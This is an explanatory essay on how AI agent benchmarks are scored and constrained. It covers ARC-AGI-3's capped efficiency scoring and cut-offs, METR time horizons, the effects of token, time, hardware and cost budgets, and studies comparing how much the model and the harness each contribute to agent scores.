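RHAE doesn't show most of an agent's lead over the human baseline because it caps each level score at 1.15. If the baseline is 40 actions, an agent that finishes in 20 has a squared ratio of 4 but scores 1.15, the same as an agent that finishes in 37. Readers need the raw action counts to see how far an agent is ahead of people.

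Frontier models have been more all-or-nothing than ARC Prize expected. Once a model has worked out how a game functions, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. Before the launch, ARC Prize thought action efficiency would continue to separate people from AI, and that an AI able to solve a game might still need far more exploration than a person. Agents that search by brute force do still need that extra exploration.

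Banwait's much smaller system, which runs an openly available model on a single graphics processor, fits the same pattern. In one run on the public games, it completed 143 of 183 levels, with a median action count 0.77 times the human baseline. It scored only 59.4%, and Banwait traced most of the lost credit to games where the agent misread the screen and got stuck. For agents like these, the score depends mostly on how many levels they complete and less on the squared penalty that ARC Prize designed to expose wasteful play.

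### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead rates the difficulty of a task, usually in software, by how long it takes a human expert. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks each model's 50% *time horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time.

The standard calculation assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. One can then write the odds of success on a task that takes a person time *t* as

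odds = (*H*/*t*)^β

where *H* is the time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls off. If *H* is four hours and β is 1, the odds on a one-hour task are 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of success. On a 16-hour task they are 1 to 4, or 20%.

RHAE compares the number of actions an agent took with the number a person took. The time horizon uses human completion time only to rate a task's difficulty, and doesn't measure how efficiently the agent worked. A model with a four-hour horizon might need only ten minutes for a task that takes an engineer four hours, or it might take a thousand more steps than the engineer would. ARC-AGI-3 also draws its human baseline from untrained members of the public, while METR uses experts.

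A time horizon isn't capped at human level, but measuring it requires increasingly long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the measure, which expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Models reached the limits of the expanded set almost immediately. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Long tasks were still scarce, and METR had estimated rather than measured the human time for many of them.

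When a model solves nearly every task in the set, the estimate of its time horizon depends more on the statistical modelling. In March, METR reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones.

Human time also tracks difficulty for AI unevenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without the standard method's straight-line assumption. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but outside that range it rose roughly as the standard method assumes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means a steady rate of doubling on METR's graph need not reflect steady progress.

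METR published its latest evaluations of public models on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The evaluations now include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on tasks that a program can check is weak evidence about work like this, even when both would take a person the same number of hours.

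## Limits on actions, time, computing and money

The length of task a model can finish also depends on when the tester stops it. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the limit on a set of cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, and its estimate of the leading models' time horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. These are 80% horizons, meaning the length of task at which a model succeeds four times out of five, so they aren't directly comparable with METR's 50% figures.

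### Seven kinds of limit

An *action budget* limits how many actions the agent may take. A *turn budget* limits exchanges between the model and the harness, each of which can include several actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* describes an agent that chooses up to four actions in each reply. A *token budget* limits the amount of text, usually including the history the model rereads every turn. *Wall-clock time* is elapsed real time, including any wait for the provider's server. *Machine limits* cover the memory and processors of the computer the agent works on. A *dollar budget* limits spending, and an *attempt budget* limits how many times the agent may start a task or submit an answer.

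Most runs have several of these limits at once, and the one reached first affects the score. *InfiX-V1* (2026), which trains a new model, reports limits of 2 hours, 500 requests to the model and 32,000 output tokens per request on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. An agent can use all 500 requests only if they average 14.4 seconds or less. A model that takes 30 seconds per request would run out of time after 240 requests, so faster servers could raise its score, while a higher request limit would have no effect.

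Token use can also grow faster than the number of turns. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of scientific judgment, raised its limit from 15 messages to 30 and then 50, and token use often grew faster than the number of messages. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens and the harness resends the whole history every time, the model reads 1,000 tokens on the first turn, 2,000 on the second and so on. Doubling the number of turns from 15 to 30 then raises the total from 120,000 tokens to 465,000, nearly four times as many.

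A limit that is too low can hide an ability almost completely. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), one model passed only 1 of 48 runs that required it to construct a simulation when it could generate at most 115,000 tokens. With a limit of 230,000, it passed 32 of 62. In the failed runs, it had used up its tokens before writing anything. In a small control, the instructions still gave the limit as 115,000 but the harness enforced 230,000. The model passed all four of those runs, so raising the enforced limit was enough to improve the results. Doubling the limit also cut the energy used per solved task by a factor of eight to fourteen, because failed runs use energy without solving a task.

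Agents working under a budget can also fail for other reasons. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens to build programs that could handle large workloads with few resources. Some agents improved substantially when the researchers removed the cut-off for runs that had hit it. But 39 of the 60 original runs had ended because the agent marked the task complete. One agent decided that a workload of millions of items contained only 49, answered those and stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

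### What the five-times cut-off costs

ARC Prize cuts off each ARC-AGI-3 level at five times the human baseline. A level finished exactly at the cut-off earns (1/5)², or 4%, and the technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* calls the score lost to the cut-off negligible.

An agent stopped on level 2 also never plays level 3 or any later level, and the later levels carry the most weight. ARC Prize's game interface has a command to restart a level but none to skip it, and the scoring formula gives credit only for an unbroken series from level 1.

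Consider an agent that needs six times the baseline on level 2 of a five-level game, because it takes that long to work out a rule, and then matches the baseline on levels 3 to 5. Without the cut-off, level 2 would earn 1/36 of its credit, and the game score would be

(1 + 2 × 1/36 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 15 = 87%

With the cut-off, the agent gets credit only for level 1 and scores 1/15, or 6.7%. The lost credit for level 2 accounts for less than half a point of the 80-point loss. If the same agent had been slow only on level 5, the cut-off would have lowered its score by at most 1.3 points.

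Whether the loss is negligible depends on what the agent would have done next. An agent that would have stayed stuck loses nothing, and the all-or-nothing pattern that ARC Prize sees in frontier models suggests that this is true of many stopped agents. However, an agent that learns slowly and then plays well can lose most of a game. The rule can hardly have affected GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, but it could have lowered its 62.7%. ARC Prize could measure the effect by letting a sample of stopped games continue.

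The cut-off is part of ARC Prize's test procedure, and other testers have chosen differently. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) stopped its agents after 1,500 actions on any level. That is 150 times the baseline on a level that takes people 10 actions, but only 2.6 times the baseline on the longest public level, where the baseline is 578. An agent stopped on that longest level could still have earned up to 15% of the level's credit by continuing, and ARC Prize's rule would have allowed it 2,890 actions. Because ARC Prize sets the cut-off at five times the baseline, raising a baseline from 16 to 20 actions raises the cut-off from 80 to 100.

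### Reasoning more and paying less

ARC Prize adopted the cut-off to save money, because it says testing a frontier model on the full benchmark costs tens of thousands of dollars. ARC Prize's results for Astra on the 55 semi-private games show how much that cost varies with reasoning effort and harness.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
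|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 at the highest effort and 35.2% for $49,791 with no reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't explain the difference, but a run's cost is roughly

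cost = number of moves × tokens per move × price per token

and extra reasoning can reduce the first factor by more than it raises the second. Suppose people need 10 actions for a level. A model that doesn't reason might wander until the cut-off at 50 moves and, at 20 cents a move, spend $10 for no credit. A model that reasons at length might spend 50 cents a move, win in 10 moves and pay $5. The model also has to reread its history on every move, however much it reasons, so each move it avoids saves more than the reasoning alone.

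The Provider Adapter harness cost less at every setting. Across the 167 pairs of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. OpenAI had already observed a likely cause in GPT-5.6 Sol. With its earlier reasoning still available, that model could build on what it had already worked out about the game, so each move took less thinking.

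Neither column of scores rises steadily with reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter, the settings from low to max differ by less than two points, about what one game is worth. ARC Prize runs each setting once, so chance could easily have put "high" on top. With the Standard harness, the score falls from 35.2% with no reasoning to 17.5% at low effort, a difference worth nearly ten games. One possible cause is that the Standard harness keeps the model's visible replies but discards its private reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the model may work through the problem in its visible reply, while at low effort it may do some of that work in private reasoning. The Provider Adapter keeps private reasoning, and with it low effort scored higher than no reasoning, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

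The low-effort run also cost less than the runs with effort set to none, medium and high. An agent that fails early in a game adds no cost for the later levels, so the most expensive agent can be one that struggles through many levels before it fails.

Other benchmarks show similar irregularities. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran two models at low, medium and high reasoning effort on 161 general office and research-style tasks, and counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all three attempts. GPT-5.4 scored 57.8%, 61.5% and 60.2% at the three levels, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 32.3%, 34.2% and 55.9%. The gap between the models was therefore about 27 points at medium effort and about 4 at high effort.

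All twelve of Astra's runs exceeded the $10,000 maximum that ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* sets for any single run on semi-private tasks. The cheapest cost $17,332. Neither the policy nor the results page explains why. The policy links to the Astra results, so ARC Prize kept the limit in the text after exceeding it. The limit may be left over from ARC-AGI-1, where ARC Prize was already using it in 2024 and a run could cost much less. ARC Prize also accepts donated computing from AI companies, so it may not have paid the full price itself, but the policy calculates costs at retail rates. The limit may not have constrained the models listed beside Astra either.

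### An early case: 172 times the computing

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, on the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the system scored 75.7% with 6 samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much computing. Only the first result met the $10,000 limit and qualified for the public leaderboard.

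The larger run used 5.7 billion tokens, compared with 33.5 million for the smaller one. At the prices ARC Prize now applies, it cost $456,000 rather than $2,680, so each additional task solved cost about $38,000. ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve one. The larger run was still scientifically useful because it showed that the system could do better on unfamiliar puzzles with more computing. The share of failed tasks fell by roughly half, from 24.3% to 12.5%.

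The o3 that OpenAI released the following April was a different version, as the company confirmed, so neither score applies to it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released version scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium.

### How success grows with tokens

The o3-preview result had only two points, too few to show the shape of the relationship. AISI and the security company Irregular traced it in more detail by giving agents up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns on hacking tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. One can write this as

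success = *a* + *b* × log₂(tokens)

where *b* is the gain per doubling. If a model's success rate goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, which AISI gives as a plausible case, *b* is about 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would then cost another 50 million tokens per attempt. About 8% of AISI's tasks fell only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same logarithmic growth, with no plateau, in simulated attacks on a company network and an industrial control system. The company-network attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. No tested model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

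Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. This biases time horizon estimates downward, and the bias grows as models become capable of longer tasks. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend line was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI still kept the smaller limit for its regular tracking. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, it did so to keep results comparable over time and because, with a higher limit, models succeed too often on the existing tasks for AISI to calculate a horizon.

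Outside cybersecurity, the gains from more tokens vary widely. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than testers usually allow. The table shows the average gain over the usual budget, or over the top of the range where testers use a range of budgets.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Expanded budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
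|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Coding agents do benefit from large token budgets, despite the small gains in coding. The usual budgets for those two benchmarks were already large, and AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, models stopped improving within a budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written.

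Two features of the experiment make the reported gains larger than a user would see. Agents could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and McFadyen and colleagues credited a run once any of them was correct. Scores counted this way can't fall, even if an agent later replaces a right answer with a wrong one, as some did on HealthBench. In half the runs, the agents also learned whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this information and 9.3 without it. Part of the apparent effect of tokens therefore comes from the number of answers allowed and the feedback on them.

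Some studies have found little benefit from larger budgets. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger token budget barely helped one model on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) later found that success on Cybench rose with spending, but by very different amounts for different models. These results are compatible, since AISI and Irregular also found that older models gained less from large budgets than newer ones.

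*Beyond Success Rate* took completed runs and calculated what each would have scored if the tester had stopped it earlier. Other testers could copy this method at little expense, but it can't show what would have happened with a larger budget. DeepSeek v4 Pro appeared to gain nothing on Cybench above $0.80 per task. However, its original run had a low limit, so it had little opportunity to spend more.

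Readers can also mistake high token use for a high token limit. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding runs that used more tokens didn't succeed more often. Agents that are stuck keep using tokens, so the runs that use the most include many with little chance of success. The finding is therefore little evidence of whether a higher limit would have helped an agent that was close to finishing.

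### Time and hardware

Agents that write and run programs also need a computer, and its memory and processing power can affect the score. Terminal-Bench 2.0 specifies an amount of each for every task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company first treated these amounts as strict maximums, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a run. Anthropic then tested the same Claude model and harness under six settings, ranging from strict maximums to no maximum. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points from the strictest setting to the one without limits.

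About two-thirds of the gain came from going beyond three times the specified amount. Up to that point, the share of runs lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in the score was small enough to be chance, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. With no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, as agents could now use methods that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large collection of Python packages, and a small machine runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves and need little memory, so the tester's choice of machine determines which approach works.

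The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a software repair test, where five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being skeptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their machines.

Under a time limit, an agent's results can also depend on how fast the provider's servers respond. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because servers respond more slowly when busy, though it didn't measure the effect. ARC Prize's platform closes a scorecard, its record of a set of games, after 24 hours. An agent that needs 30 seconds per action can take 2,880 actions in that time, fewer than the five-times rule allows on the longest public level alone.

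Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set new limits for version 4.0. It ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources, then chose limits that didn't affect the results, including 8 hours for every task. Frontier models now rarely run out of time, though Anthropic's Sonnet 5 occasionally did, and it also reached its output token limit.

When a tester relaxes two limits together, the reader has to work out which one mattered. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), which asks agents to design physical devices, raised the time limit from 2 hours to 4 and the limit on trial evaluations from 40 to 60. The mean score rose from 9.8% to 15.0%. Under both sets of limits, the average run used about three-quarters of its time and only a third of its trials, so time was probably the tighter limit. But most of the gain came from two of the 16 tasks, and on another task the score fell even though the agent used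 60 trials instead of 5.

### A competition with a fixed budget

The ARC Prize 2026 competition gives every entrant one graphics processor, nine hours and no internet connection. Entrants can't call a frontier model on a company's servers, so they run models small enough to fit on the machine. All three winners of the first milestone prize, which closed on June 30, used open models of 27 or 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

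If an agent plays the 55 private games one after another, nine hours leaves just under ten minutes for each. An agent that takes 200 actions in a game then has about three seconds per action, including thinking time. Astra reasons at length before every move, which would be impossible in that time even if the model fit on the machine.

Banwait reports an official hidden-set score of 16.53% under the nine-hour limit. This isn't necessarily the winning score, since ARC Prize named the milestone winners without giving their scores. It also isn't directly comparable with Astra's 99.9%, which was achieved on different hidden games with a far larger budget.

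A fixed budget of this kind makes entries comparable without calculating prices, and it stops entrants from winning by spending more during the test. It also keeps the private games away from model providers. But it means the competition can't measure what the best available models can do.

### Curves, and three ways to level the budget

A *cost-performance curve* plots a system's score against its cost. ARC Prize's leaderboard shows cost in dollars and connects the points for the same model at different reasoning levels. One setting *dominates* another if it scores at least as high, costs no more, and is better on score or cost. Among Astra's twelve results, only two are not dominated: the Provider Adapter at max (98.6% for $17,332) and at high (99.9% for $18,817).

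A related measure, cost per success, divides the total cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. Suppose 100 attempts with a low limit cost $100 and solve 5 tasks, or $20 per success. With a higher limit, they cost $300 and solve 40, or $7.50 per success. With a very high limit, they cost $1,000 and solve 50, or $20 per success again. AISI and Irregular found that cost per success also fell and then rose in their own data, and they suggest looking for the lowest point when choosing a budget. In this example, a budget set at the lowest point would miss ten tasks that the model can solve with the highest limit.

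When two systems use different amounts of resources, a tester who wants a single comparison has to decide what to hold equal. Equal spending suits buyers, who care about the total cost rather than the number of tokens. Shi and colleagues found that weaker models used more tokens than frontier models at every level of difficulty but still cost only a third to a half as much per attempt. With equal spending, the weaker model therefore gets two or three attempts for each one by the frontier model. However, prices can change even when the systems don't. ARC Prize has recalculated the cost of o3-preview twice since the test, each time using the price of a different OpenAI model.

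Giving every agent the same token limit removes prices from the comparison and makes it easier to see where an improvement comes from. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) compared web-browsing agents that had extra memory and skill modules with a plain agent that used a similar number of tokens to take more steps. On the benchmark WebArena, the plain agent had the best average success rate with all three models tested. Much of the modules' apparent advantage had therefore come from extra computing. But a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model, and an equal limit penalizes models that write at length. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Opus 5 used 6.5 billion, so a limit based on Opus 5's use would have stopped many of Sonnet 5's runs.

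The third choice is to give each system as much as it can use and compare them where their curves flatten. This is the right comparison for a safety tester who needs to know what a well-funded attacker could do with a model, and it doesn't penalize slow systems. It is also the most expensive choice, and sometimes there is no plateau. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat when a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one point at the current rate. On AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens. A curve can also flatten because the agent has hit another limit, such as a maximum number of turns.

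McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at equal token budgets, over a wide range of budgets, and publishing the whole curve of scores against budget. For buyers, I would add a second axis showing the cost in dollars.

Curves of score against token budget are most useful when they cross. For example, if one model leads by 40% to 30% at 1 million tokens but trails by 45% to 60% at 50 million, testing at either budget alone would give a clear ranking that the other budget would reverse.

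## Separating the model's contribution from the harness's

Changing the harness can reverse rankings, as changing the budget can. Several research groups have tried to measure how much the model and the harness each contribute to an agent's score, and their headline results seem to conflict.

### What a harness controls

Wang and colleagues define a harness as three procedures, which one can label C, U and T. At step *t*, a run has a state *s*ₜ, which includes the history so far, the files, any plan, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget. Each step then has three parts:

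- *c*ₜ = C(*s*ₜ): the harness builds the context.
- *a*ₜ ~ π(· | *c*ₜ): the model replies. The reply is a random draw from those the model might give to that context.
- (*o*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) ~ U(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ): the harness carries out the reply, collects an observation and updates the state.

T checks the state before every step and ends the run when its stopping rule applies. The model appears only in the second line, and its reply depends on the context *c*ₜ, not the full state. If C leaves out an old observation, the model can use it only by retrieving it again.

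An agent's memory depends largely on the harness. C. Wang and colleagues built a harness in which they could switch off one mechanism at a time. With input limited to about 65,000 tokens and no summaries of old history, the open model Qwen3.6-35B ran out of context in 67 of 72 runs on browser tasks, and its score fell from 0.44 to 0.05. But summaries can also remove something the model needs. In 38 of 237 inspected *Harness-Bench* runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the Nanobot harness replaced a tool's result with a notice about compaction before the model had read the result.

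Tools involve both C, which describes them to the model, and U, which executes the calls. Some harnesses save context by hiding tools behind a search function. When Wang and colleagues tried this, Qwen found the tools but called them directly by name, which the harness didn't allow. It made this mistake in 95 of 96 runs on clinical calculations, using three times as many tokens for the same score.

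The harness also handles retries and checks. A bare harness passes a raw error message to the model, while a more elaborate one might repeat a request that timed out, reject an empty answer, or return to an earlier checkpoint when the agent keeps repeating itself. A harness can also affect how long a model keeps trying. When the plan was not displayed on every turn, the median length of GPT-OSS-120B's browser runs fell from 176.5 turns to 63, and its score fell from 0.18 to about zero. Removing the plan made no clear difference to Qwen's score on the same tasks.

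### Splitting a score into parts

Suppose a tester runs two models in a bare harness and in one that checks the agent's work.

| | Bare harness | Checking harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 60 | 64 | 62 |
| Model Q | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Average | 55 | 67 | 61 |

P leads by 10 points in the bare harness and trails by 6 in the other. Perhaps Q makes more careless errors, which the checks catch. Each score in the table is a sum of four terms:

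score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction

The model effect is a model's average minus the overall average, so it is +1 for P and −1 for Q. The harness effects are −6 and +6. Adding these effects to the overall average gives P an expected score of 61 + 1 − 6 = 56 in the bare harness. P scores 60, and the extra 4 points are the *interaction*, which measures how well a particular model suits a particular harness. The interaction is +4 or −4 in each of the four cells. If the tester repeats the runs, a fifth term is the difference between each run's score and the average for its model-harness pair.

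Squaring each effect and averaging over the cells gives the variance in scores due to that effect. The model accounts for 1 squared point (about 2% of the total), the harness for 36 (about 68%) and the interaction for 16 (about 30%).

P's lead is 2 × (1 + 4) = 10 points in the bare harness and 2 × (1 − 4) = −6 in the checking harness. The harness effect cancels out of both, so a harness that adds 30 points to every model's score doesn't change the rankings. With two models and two harnesses, the ranking reverses exactly when the interaction is larger than the model effect.

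Many studies use a different summary, from Zhang and colleagues. *Harness variance* is the variance of one model's scores across harnesses, averaged over the models, and *model variance* is the variance across models within one harness, averaged over the harnesses. In the example, they are 52 and 17. Wang and colleagues proved that both figures include the whole interaction (52 = 36 + 16 and 17 = 1 + 16), so their ratio shows whether the harness effect is larger than the model effect, but not whether rankings are stable.

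### The argument that the harness matters more

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues argued that when models of similar ability work on long tasks, harness variance is often at least as large as model variance. They excluded short tasks and comparisons in which one model is much stronger than the others.

Part of their evidence comes from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, the six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in the standardized SEAL harness, a spread of 4.9 points. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45.9% in that harness to 55.4% in Claude Code, a gain of about twice that spread. However, this comparison includes only one model in both harnesses, and Anthropic built Claude Code for its own models. If the other five models gained just as much from a better harness, the ranking wouldn't change.

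The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents on nine benchmarks, shows larger gaps between harnesses. On a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a harness designed for working with code, and 34% in a general-purpose harness. GPT-5 at medium effort fell from 46% to 12%. Both models lost 34 points, so Sonnet led by 22 points in either harness. OpenAI's o4-mini lost nearly 48 points, so the choice of harness affected some models more than others.

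Zhang and colleagues also cite a search tool that raised SWE-bench Pro scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points and reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. This is weak evidence of an interaction between model and harness. If both models had the tool, their gains differed by only about 0.1 point, so their order could reverse only if their original scores were about that close. If only one had it, the reversal shows that the tool helps, which could happen without any interaction.

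In other examples, an automatically improved harness raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%, and a company raised its agent's success rate from 80% to 100% by cutting its tools from 15 to 2. These results show how much a harness can matter, but not how much it usually does, because developers are more likely to publish changes that worked.

### The controlled grid

To control for differences like these, Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. They chose GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 because their scores on a coding leaderboard were nearly equal, from 44.6 to 45.4. Every run was limited to 50 steps and 120 seconds per step.

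The minimal harness kept the whole history in order, described every tool at length and didn't retry failed calls. The improved harness summarized older steps, retrieved relevant ones, offered fewer tools and retried calls after temporary failures. The full harness also ran a self-check at every step, detected repeated actions, validated outputs and could return to earlier checkpoints. The scores are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over the two runs.

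| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. Harness variance averaged 18.48 squared points, 7.8 times the average model variance of 2.37. Harness variance was larger in both runs, by a factor of 8.7 in the first and 6.8 in the second.

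The likely reasons the harness helped are visible in the logs. In the minimal harness, agents often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier evidence or broke passing tests. In the improved harness, they made smaller changes. The full harness caught many incomplete fixes and useless test commands before the agent submitted its work.

Zhang and colleagues count six ranking reversals among nine comparisons, each of two models across two harnesses. Three of the six depend on a half-point lead, or one extra success in 200 attempts, where the models had tied in the first run. The other three appeared in both runs, and all occur because GLM-5.1 gained so much from the full harness. It rose from last place in the improved harness to first in the full one.

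The grid is good evidence that a harness can matter more than the model, but the 7.8 ratio depends heavily on the design. The researchers selected models with almost equal scores and built harnesses that differed a lot, so a high ratio was likely. They don't claim that the ratio applies generally.

Recovery from a mistake depends on the model as well as the harness. In *Harness-Bench*, the open model Qwen3.8-27B repeatedly tried to call a file-reading tool that the Goose harness doesn't have, while other models in Goose read the files through the command line. The harness was the same, so the difference in recovery came from the model. One theoretical argument for a large harness effect understates the model's role. It holds that a better model makes fewer mistakes, but that the response to a mistake depends on the harness, which has to detect the problem and return useful feedback.

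### Studies with a larger model effect

Shi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in the Harbor study of September 2026. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, with three trials for each combination of benchmark, model and harness. After accounting for benchmark difficulty, they estimated that the best and worst models differed by 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 5.2 times the difference of 0.087 between the best and worst harnesses.

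This figure compares ranges, so it isn't on the same scale as the 7.8 from the controlled grid, which compares variances. The square root of 7.8 is about 2.8, so the typical spread in points across harnesses in the grid was nearly three times the spread across models.

The eight models in the Harbor study ranged from Claude Opus 4.6 down to GPT-5 nano, a small, cheap model. Such a wide range of ability makes the model effect large regardless of the harness. Each model ran in only two harnesses, the shared Terminus-2 and its developer's own. No Claude model ran in OpenAI's Codex and no GPT model ran in Claude Code, so the study can't fully separate the quality of a developer's harness from its fit with that developer's models.

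The harness still had a consistent effect. Shi and colleagues looked for the main patterns in the scores. The largest explained 67% of the variation and corresponded to general ability. The second explained about 10% and cleanly separated the runs in developers' own harnesses from those in Terminus-2.

Their later test on 82 difficult tasks included stronger models, and changing the harness affected scores about as much as switching between the top two models. GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% of the tasks in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2, a difference of 8.5 points. It led Claude Opus 4.8 by 7.3 points when each model used its developer's harness and by 3.6 when both used Terminus-2. But Opus scored 20.7% in Claude Code, so comparing that result with GPT-5.5's in Terminus-2 would have ranked Opus higher.

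Wang and colleagues' medical study has a more complete design because it ran every model in every harness, with three runs of each task and 8,025 runs in total. The model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%. Harness variance was smaller than model variance in all four types of task, at 0.18 to 0.64 times the size. Among three of the five models, however, it was 1.45 times as large on questions about long patient histories, so even within one study, whether the harness or the model contributed more variance depended on which models were included.

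On the clinical calculations and patient histories, the harness mainly affected whether the agent delivered an answer. Answer rates differed between harnesses by as much as 54 percentage points. On questions that agents answered in every harness, average scores usually differed by only 0.02 to 0.06. A harness can therefore lower a model's score by many points without making its reasoning noticeably worse.

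Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Final Scores* that model rankings held across harnesses on 36 research and engineering tasks lasting 2 to 12 hours. They ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code in Claude Code, in each developer's own harness (also Claude Code for Opus) and in the open-source OpenCode. The best score from three runs changed by at most 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averages changed somewhat more. Kimi gained 0.055 in its own harness, while GPT-5.5 gained 0.019 in its own, too little to overcome Opus's average lead of 0.076 in Claude Code. The harness affected how reliably a model reached a good result more than it affected the best result it could reach.

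### When the harness effect averages to zero

A study can also find no harness effect because gains for some models cancel losses for others. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group than the May claim, tested four models in both Claude Code and Codex on 98 tasks from experimental science. Neither harness's developer made any of the four models.

| Model | Score in Codex | Score in Claude Code | Change from Codex to Claude Code |
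|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37.6 | 22.1 | −15.5 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 37.6 | 32.0 | −5.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.8 | 47.4 | +6.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32.9 | 47.0 | +14.1 |

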